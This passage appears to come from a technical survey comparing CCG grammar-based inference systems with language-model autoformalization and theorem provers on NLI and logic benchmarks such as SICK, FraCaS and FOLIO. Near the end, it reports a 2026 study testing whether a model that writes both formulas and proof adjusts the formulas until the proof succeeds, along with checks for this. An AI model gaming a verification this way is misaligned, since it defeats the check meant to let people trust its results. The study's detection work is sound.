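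Current hybrids are built around a language model. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), the model first gives a verdict, then the system validates it and attempts a repair if the result is uncertain. The test sets include FOLIO and ProverQA, which require longer chains of reasoning than most NLI problems. Averaged over five language models, accuracy was 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA, about five points above the strongest competing method on each. The model's first verdict alone was not reliably better than its ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the gain came from the checking.

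### Newer language models

The widest recent test on the sets in this comparison is the French one. Beauchemin and colleagues included translations of FraCaS, SICK, RTE-3 and part of XNLI, a multilingual extension of MultiNLI:

| Model | FraCaS | SICK | RTE-3 | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 80.2% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61.8% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| o1 | 45.1% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 67.5% |
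| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.5% | 28.6% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

In an earlier comparison by Skandalis and colleagues, the French version of LangPro scored 71.1% on SICK and beat all seven neural models tested. All four large models in the table score higher than that, though none was trained on SICK.

The FraCaS column seems to favour logic. The best of the 95 models, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 66.3%, and Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models still struggle with structured logical reasoning. But there are good reasons to distrust their figures. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored almost the same on FraCaS as Claude Opus 4. Its 28.6% on SICK is exactly the share of entailments in that set, so it was probably answering "entailment" nearly every time, which would also explain its FraCaS score. Several other small models scored exactly 60.3%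 on FraCaS, so they also seem to have given one constant answer.

The prompt, as printed, also wrongly asks whether the second sentence entails the first, although the second sentence is the hypothesis. A model that followed this instruction literally would get one-way entailments wrong, and careful models may be more likely to follow it literally. This could be why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini on FraCaS, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompt produced scores above 80% on RTE-3. Even so, the FraCaS scores are too doubtful to count as evidence that ccgcomp would outperform a large neural model.

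Other tests suggest that reasoning models have improved at the kind of problem where RoBERTa failed. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were given about 300 problems and, depending on the prompt, correctly answered 91% to 100% of those they completed. These reasoning problems don't come from the NLI sets, so the results don't show whether the models now handle "few" and "exactly twelve".

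Nobody appears to have published scores for the 2026 generation of models on FraCaS, MED, HANS, CAD or JSeM. The position on each set is therefore as follows:

| Test set | Logic-based lead when measured | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| SICK | 82% to 56% (2022) | No. Neural models trained on SICK probably match or beat ccgcomp, and untrained ones reach 84% in French. |
| FraCaS, four sections | About 96% to 63% (2022) | Unclear. The only recent scores are unreliable and cover the full French set. |
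| MED, quantifiers | 97% and 92% to 57% and 55% (2022) | Not tested on current models |
| HANS, non-entailments | 83% to 56% (2022) | Not tested on current models |
| CAD | 92% to 58% (2022) | Not tested on current models |
| JSeM, comparatives | 84.5% to 77.4% (2025) | Not tested on current models, and too small to be secure even in 2025 |

The logic systems' untested leads over neural models will probably shrink, and some may already be gone. On SICK, neural models without special training went from below the majority baseline to 84% within a few years, though in another language. MED and HANS use short sentences and everyday words, and they seem within reach of a model that can follow a longer chain of reasoning. CAD has only 257 problems, so a direct comparison would take little time or money.

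## Can a language model write the formulas instead of a grammar?

A current language model can translate an English sentence into a first-order formula without a parser or templates, and a theorem prover can then do the reasoning as before. Researchers call this translation autoformalization. Nobody appears to have compared this design with a grammar-based system such as ccgcomp on the same NLI problems, so the evidence comes mostly from logic puzzles and comparisons between formulas.

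### LINC, Logic-LM and FOLIO

Two systems from 2023 established the design. In *LINC* (2023), a language model takes the place of the parser and formula builder, and the prover is Prover9, an older program for first-order logic. Suppose the premises are "Every student passed some exam" and "Ann is a student", and the conclusion is "Ann passed some exam". The system works as follows:

1. The language model translates all three sentences. The first might become ∀x(student(x) → ∃y(exam(y) ∧ passed(x, y))).
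2. Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion and its negation. The answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.
3. The program repeats both steps with fresh translations and takes the most common answer.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes a later test of LINC with ten translations per problem, where only the translations that Prover9 could read counted in the vote. If four were unreadable and the other six gave three votes for "true", two for "uncertain" and one for "false", the answer would be "true", with only three of the ten translations supporting it. Voting reduces the effect of random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

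Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, added a repair step. If the solver cannot parse a formula, the program sends the error message back to the language model, together with a list of common mistakes and their corrections, and prompts it for a new version. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, call this kind of check the most widely adopted in the field. It catches errors of form, such as a missing bracket, but misses well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning because they produce no error message.

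FOLIO became a standard test for these systems. It has about 500 short stories with some 2,400 premises and 1,400 conclusions, which experts translated into first-order logic. Its makers ran a prover on these formulas and removed problems where the result differed from the label, but many mistakes remained. Brunello and colleagues found enough ambiguous and incorrect formulas in the validation problems to distort model scores substantially, and released a corrected version. Accuracy on FOLIO, such as the 88.4% average in *Prove What You Can*, measures translation only indirectly, because a system can reach the right answer from a wrong formula.

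### Translation by current models

Published results conflict, and in their survey Brunello and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in the task. Some researchers give the model a list of predicates with their meanings, and others let it invent its own. The survey concludes that frontier reasoning models do well when they are given the list and simply asked to think step by step.

A test with the proof assistant Lean suggests that translation improved a great deal during 2026. Lean can check that a formal statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the English. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Lean's check overstates translation quality. For one agent-based system, the gap was 29.5 percentage points, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real translation errors.

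Newer models did much better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the acceptance rate was 21% for GPT-5.2's own single-attempt translations and 83% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A further review found real errors in only four of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, and concluded that the judge had wrongly rejected the other 50. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in this review, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. The test also did not include NLI problems, where the premise and the hypothesis often express the same idea in different words.

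Small models are far less reliable. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) collected 3,000 translations of long, logically complex sentences from three open models with up to about seven billion parameters. Of these, 1,288 (43%) were malformed and only 692 (23%) matched the reference. On three sets of simpler sentences, between 66% and 74% of translations matched.

### Comparing formulas with Vampire

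In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) compared neural translations directly with the output of a CCG pipeline. They ran ccg2lambda, with depccg as the parser, on the sentences in SICK. They kept a sentence pair only if its label was entailment or contradiction and ccg2lambda's proof gave that label. This left 2,392 training sentences and 2,580 test sentences, each with a formula in event semantics.

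Two kinds of model then had to produce the same formulas:

- **Fine-tuned models.** T5-Small and T5-Base, two fairly small networks that convert one text into another, learned from the training sentences.
- **Prompted models.** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 received five examples and brief instructions on notation. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning effort.

Vampire tested whether each formula was equivalent to the reference, meaning that each entails the other. Funakura and colleagues also converted both formulas into boxes like Boxer's and calculated an overlap score from the conditions they share. This score can hide important differences. "Something jumped high" scores 0.5 against the reference "something jumped", and "something was eaten" also scores 0.5 against "something ate". The first formula still entails its reference, but in the second case there is no entailment in either direction.

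The T5 models learned two versions of the formulas. For "There is no biker jumping in the air", ccg2lambda produces roughly this:

¬∃x(biker(x) ∧ ∃e(jump(e) ∧ subj(e) = x ∧ ∃y(air(y) ∧ in(e, y))))

The normalised version moves the quantifiers to the front, after any initial negation, and numbers the variables in a fixed order:

¬∃e∃x∃y(biker(x) ∧ jump(e) ∧ subj(e) = x ∧ air(y) ∧ in(e, y))

| Model | Formulas | Identical to reference | Equivalent to reference | Overlap score | Malformed |
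|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | original | 10% | 19% | 0.54 | 24% |
| T5-Small | normalised | 41% | 44% | 0.75 | 2% |
| T5-Base | original | 32% | 63% | 0.87 | 3% |
| T5-Base | normalised | 67% | 69% | 0.88 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | normalised | 33% | 49% | 0.82 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | normalised | 28% | 47% | 0.73 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | normalised | 32% | 51% | 0.80 | 1% |

Almost half of GPT-5's formulas were not equivalent to the reference, despite its high overlap score of 0.80. Normalising made the task easier, especially for T5-Small, whose share of equivalent formulas more than doubled. T5-Base's share rose by about five points, while its overlap score barely changed.

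Accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex, and T5-Base beat GPT-5 at every level. Sentences with "and" or "or" caused the largest drop. Prepositional phrases also lowered accuracy for both models, while passives lowered it for only one.

Funakura and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the 771 formulas from T5-Base that were well formed but not equivalent to the reference. Of these, 49% had the wrong number of quantifiers. In "There are no children playing and waiting", for example, T5-Base merged playing and waiting into one event. Another 33% had a wrong predicate name, such as *loud* instead of *loudly*. Some of the remaining errors could produce false proofs. T5-Base left "excitedly" out of "There is no dog excitedly playing with water in the grass", so a prover could wrongly conclude that no dog is calmly playing with water there.

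### Why 51% is hard to interpret

The reference formulas are ccg2lambda's own output, so ccg2lambda would score 100% and the experiment can't show whether a grammar or a language model translates better. The selection also removed every pair for which ccg2lambda had failed to find the right proof.

A sound translation by GPT-5 can count as wrong if it uses a different predicate name for the same meaning, because Vampire treats the two names as unrelated. GPT-5 had only five examples to learn the pipeline's conventions from, while T5-Base had more than two thousand, so part of T5-Base's lead probably comes from practice with the notation.

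Some of the reference formulas are questionable. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", the pipeline introduces one bench for the man and another for the woman, without requiring them to be the same bench. A translation with a single bench would be closer to the normal meaning but would fail the test. For "Three boys are jumping in the leaves", the reference contains boy(x) ∧ three(x), which treats being three as a property like being tall. A formula with three different boys would fail too.

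Funakura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test inference itself. A proof depends on both formulas in a pair, and if errors in the two sentences were independent, GPT-5 would match the reference on both in only about 26% of pairs, and T5-Base in about 47%. But a proof can still succeed when the formulas don't match the reference. For example, if a model writes *loud* for "loudly" in both the premise and the hypothesis, the prover can still match the two. End-to-end accuracy could therefore be much higher than one would expect from the equivalence scores, and a current model at full reasoning effort would probably do better still.

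### From meaning graphs to propositional logic

One neural translator has end-to-end results on NLI. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations between Natural Language Sentences* (Feng and Hunter, 2024) uses a pre-trained parser to turn each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom. A second program converts the graph into a formula, replaces each quantified variable with a constant, and treats every simple statement as a single symbol that is true or false. The result is in propositional logic, which has "and" and "not" but no quantifiers, so a SAT solver can handle it.

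This simplifies the reasoning but has considerable drawbacks. AMR leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so "a boy" and "the boys" have the same representation. The system also treats a car in the premise and a car in the hypothesis as the same car.

Feng and Hunter add two shortcuts to make up for missing knowledge. The first treats two statements as the same if a neural network rates their wording as similar enough. This lets the system infer that a man leaning over a pickup truck is touching a truck. The second, called forgetting, deletes any statement in the premises that the hypothesis doesn't mention before the system tests for contradiction. Suppose the premise is that you are sleeping, the hypothesis is that you are walking, and an added explanation is that nobody can walk while sleeping on a bed. Without forgetting, the system can't derive a contradiction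 because the premise doesn't say you are on a bed.

Feng and Hunter point out that neither shortcut is logically valid. If the premise is "A and not B" and the hypothesis is "A", forgetting B yields a contradiction even though the hypothesis follows from the premise.

On samples of 1,500 problems with equal numbers of each label, the system's accuracy was 72% on SICK and 54% on MultiNLI. It recognised only half of the neutral pairs in SICK, which are far more common in the full dataset than in the sample. With SICK's usual mix of labels, its accuracy would be about 65%, well below ccgcomp's 82%.

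The effect of forgetting is clearest on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote an explanation for each answer. With those explanations as extra premises, forgetting raised the share of contradictions found from 2% to 68% but lowered the share of neutral pairs recognised from 73% to 2%. Reported accuracy rose from 57% to 58%, but the 58% leaves out 135 problems for which the system found both an entailment and a contradiction. If those count as errors, accuracy falls to about 53%, so forgetting made the system worse overall.

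### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas. It has no access to the English, so it can't test whether the formulas are faithful to it. Consider the premises "Every boy ran" and "Tom is a boy", and the hypothesis "Tom ran". Suppose the language model writes ∧ where it should write an arrow:

∀x(boy(x) ∧ run(x))

This means that everything is a boy who ran. The prover derives run(tom), the proof is valid, and the answer "entailment" is correct. With the hypothesis "Ann ran", the same formula also gives a valid proof, but the answer "entailment" is wrong. A test set with only the first problem would not expose the mistake. The same weakness explains how wrong formulas passed FOLIO's prover check, and how the two benches got into Funakura and colleagues' reference set.

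The Formal Atlas provides a real example from experts. It is a collection of semantic theories encoded in Rocq (formerly Coq), which Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026), in *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, presented in November 2026. One of the theories is Montague's 1973 grammar for a fragment of English. The first version of the encoding got two of Montague's clauses wrong:

- Verb phrases had the wrong type, which forced unnecessary operators into the formulas for sentences.
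- "Necessarily" covered all possible worlds, but only at the present time. A statement that is true in every world now and false in some world tomorrow would have counted as necessary.

The proofs succeeded in both cases because the theorems followed from the definitions as written. Only comparing the encoding with Montague's paper revealed the mistakes. Language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, assisted throughout the project, but Chatzikyriakidis and Talman do not attribute the two errors to them.

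The corrected version includes stronger checks. It interprets sentences in two ways, once through Montague's intermediate logic and once directly from the grammatical tree, and proves that the results agree. It also covers a famous invalid inference, from "The temperature is ninety" and "The temperature rises" to "Ninety rises", by proving from the English trees that a countermodel exists. These checks would catch many translation errors, though the two interpretations can still share a misreading of the source.

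Another risk is that a model writing the formulas and the proof together can adjust the formulas until the proof works. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests for this on 303 problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, by asking the model to prove a conclusion and, separately, to prove that the conclusion is false. If both attempts succeed, at least one set of formulas is normally unfaithful. The paper also tries a two-stage procedure in which the formulas can't change once the model starts the proof. LINC removes part of this problem by leaving the proof to a theorem prover, but its language model can still see the conclusion while it translates the premises.

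### Grammar and language model, point by point

A language model returns a formula for almost any sentence, whereas a grammar fails when it lacks a category, rule or template. But wide coverage of words and topics is different from reliable handling of new sentence structures. The SLOG test set measures the latter by training systems on sentences without relative clauses or "wh" questions and then testing them on both, as well as on deeper nesting. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reports these results:

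| System | How it combines words | All structures | Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep in mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser | Hand-written rules | 70.8% | 99.5% |
| Wei's network | Rules learned from data | 67.3% | 100% |
| T5 | No explicit rules | 40.6% | 0% |
| LLaMA | No explicit rules | 40.1% | 0% |

The T5 and LLaMA figures come from an older study and are weak evidence about current models. The rule-based approach also fails completely on some sentence patterns. AM-Parser scored 0% on relative clauses about an indirect object, because its rules have no operation for them. Wei's network, which uses simplified CCG categories, got either all or none of the examples of a given pattern right. It handled questions about a subject ("Who cleaned a cake?") but no active questions about an object ("What did a mouse award to a girl?"). Moving the object to the front changes the verb's category,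 and the training data has no examples of that change.

Predicate names are a strength of grammars. ccg2lambda names a predicate after the word's base form, so "passed" becomes the same predicate in every sentence. A language model has to choose. Brunello and colleagues give three reasonable translations of "Every student passed some exam":

- ∀x(student(x) → ∃y(exam(y) ∧ passed(x, y)))
- ∀x(student(x) → passed-some-exam(x))
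- ∀x(student(x) → ∃y∃g(exam(y) ∧ grade(x, y, g) ∧ sufficient(g)))

If the model uses the second formula for a premise and writes the hypothesis as ∃y(exam(y) ∧ passed(ann, y)), the prover can't use that premise to prove the hypothesis. Translating all the sentences in one request reduces this risk. Giving the model a fixed list of predicates also reduces it, but someone has to supply the list.

A grammar-based pipeline with a fixed parser also gives the same formula each time, whereas a language model's output varies between runs. In Funakura and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's share of equivalent formulas had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points over three runs, even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. GPT-5's standard deviation was 0.9 points.

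Errors are easier to trace in a grammar's templates than in a language model, although a neural parser is just as opaque. Anyone who reads logic can see that a language model has dropped "excitedly" from a formula, but there is no template to edit, and changing the prompt may alter the formulas for other sentences.

Language models can also add unstated knowledge to a formula. A model translating "Ann saw a boy" might add person(x) to boy(x), because boys are people. The prover can then derive "Ann saw a person" without WordNet. That could help on the RTE sets but would break the rules of FraCaS, and the formula doesn't show which part came from the sentence. A grammar-based system adds such facts as separate axioms that a reader can inspect or remove. A language model could supply separate axioms too, but the prompt would have to separate translating the sentence from adding background knowledge.

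A grammar takes less computation than a language model but more expert labour. depccg runs quickly on a laptop, while LINC needs several calls to a language model for each problem. Funakura and colleagues tested the GPT models only on normalised formulas to limit the expense. For the grammar approach, experts have to write the semantic templates. ccgcomp has about 700 of them, and the Japanese version needed new ones. A language model needs a prompt and a few examples, so it takes much less work to try on a new language or type of text.

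### Using both

FOL-Proof uses a grammar to check the language model. Clark and Katz chose the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar in a different formalism from CCG. The system handles each sentence as follows:

1. The language model writes a formula.
2. The grammar produces its own analyses of the sentence, and a second program lists the possible scopes of the quantifiers, so "Every student saw a teacher" gets two formulas.
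3. The solver Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these.
4. If it is, the system certifies the formula. It rejects the formula only after a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

Clark and Katz tested the method on three sets of reasoning puzzles in simple, regular English, using small language models as translators. In the table, "unchecked" means the system used the first translation that the reasoning program could run. "Strict" means it answered only if it had certified every sentence in the puzzle. "Certified if possible" means it used an unchecked translation only where no certified one existed. Each cell gives the share of all questions answered correctly, then the accuracy on the questions the system answered.

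| Test set | Unchecked | Strict | Certified if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% / 85.2% | 25.5% / 100% | 79.0% / 88.0% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% / 88.4% | 70.2% / 100% | 92.8% / 96.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% / 98.6% | 56.7% / 100% | 87.4% / 100% |

The strict method never gave a wrong answer, but on ProofWriter it left about three quarters of the questions unanswered, because one uncertified sentence blocks the whole puzzle. The language model also only selects a reading, since every certified formula is equivalent to one that the grammar has already produced. The fallback method makes better use of the model but gives some wrong answers.

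A translation that the grammar allows can still be wrong. The grammar allows "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, which speakers would rarely intend, and the system certified five translations with that meaning. The method also needs a set of conventions for each test set. Clark and Katz wrote these conventions with help from a language model, but ordinary news text would be much harder to cover.

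Certification can also guide repairs. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave the language model up to three more attempts at each. Simply asking again fixed 4.8%, and a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the grammar's own formulas raised it to 62.6%, but the model could then largely copy the answer.

A grammar can also produce training data for a language model. Brunello and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Christopher Hahn and colleagues that used established symbolic parsers to convert sentences into formulas on a large scale, then trained a neural translator on them. Funakura and colleagues take the same approach with their T5 models. They also suggest having a prompted language model propose several formulas and a fine-tuned parser or a prover select or repair one.

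In July 2026, Pareschi proposed keeping the grammar as the translator and using it to check the language model's claims. The model writes ordinary English, and a CCG parser builds a derivation and a lambda term from that text. "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa" is grammatical, so parsing alone doesn't reveal the error. But the lambda term contains the separate claims that Zeus is a god and that he is Aztec, and a program could look up the second in a database and reject it. CCG can assign a meaning to an unfinished sentence, so this check could happen as soon as the model has written "Zeus".

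The derivation also records whether a claim is asserted or embedded. A system should flag "The brother of Esau was Elijah" as false, an error that a commercial language model made, but not "The system claimed that the brother of Esau was Elijah". Methods that split a text into isolated facts lose that distinction.

Pareschi has not built or tested the full system. An ambiguous sentence would yield several lambda terms, so he suggests either checking only the claims that appear in all the likely parses or weighting claims by the parser's confidence. He also sketches a version in which the parser blocks words that don't fit while the language model is writing. An incremental parser sometimes has to revise its analysis later in the sentence, so a strict block could rule out a good continuation. For ordinary language, he therefore prefers to let the parser adjust the probabilities of the next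 words.
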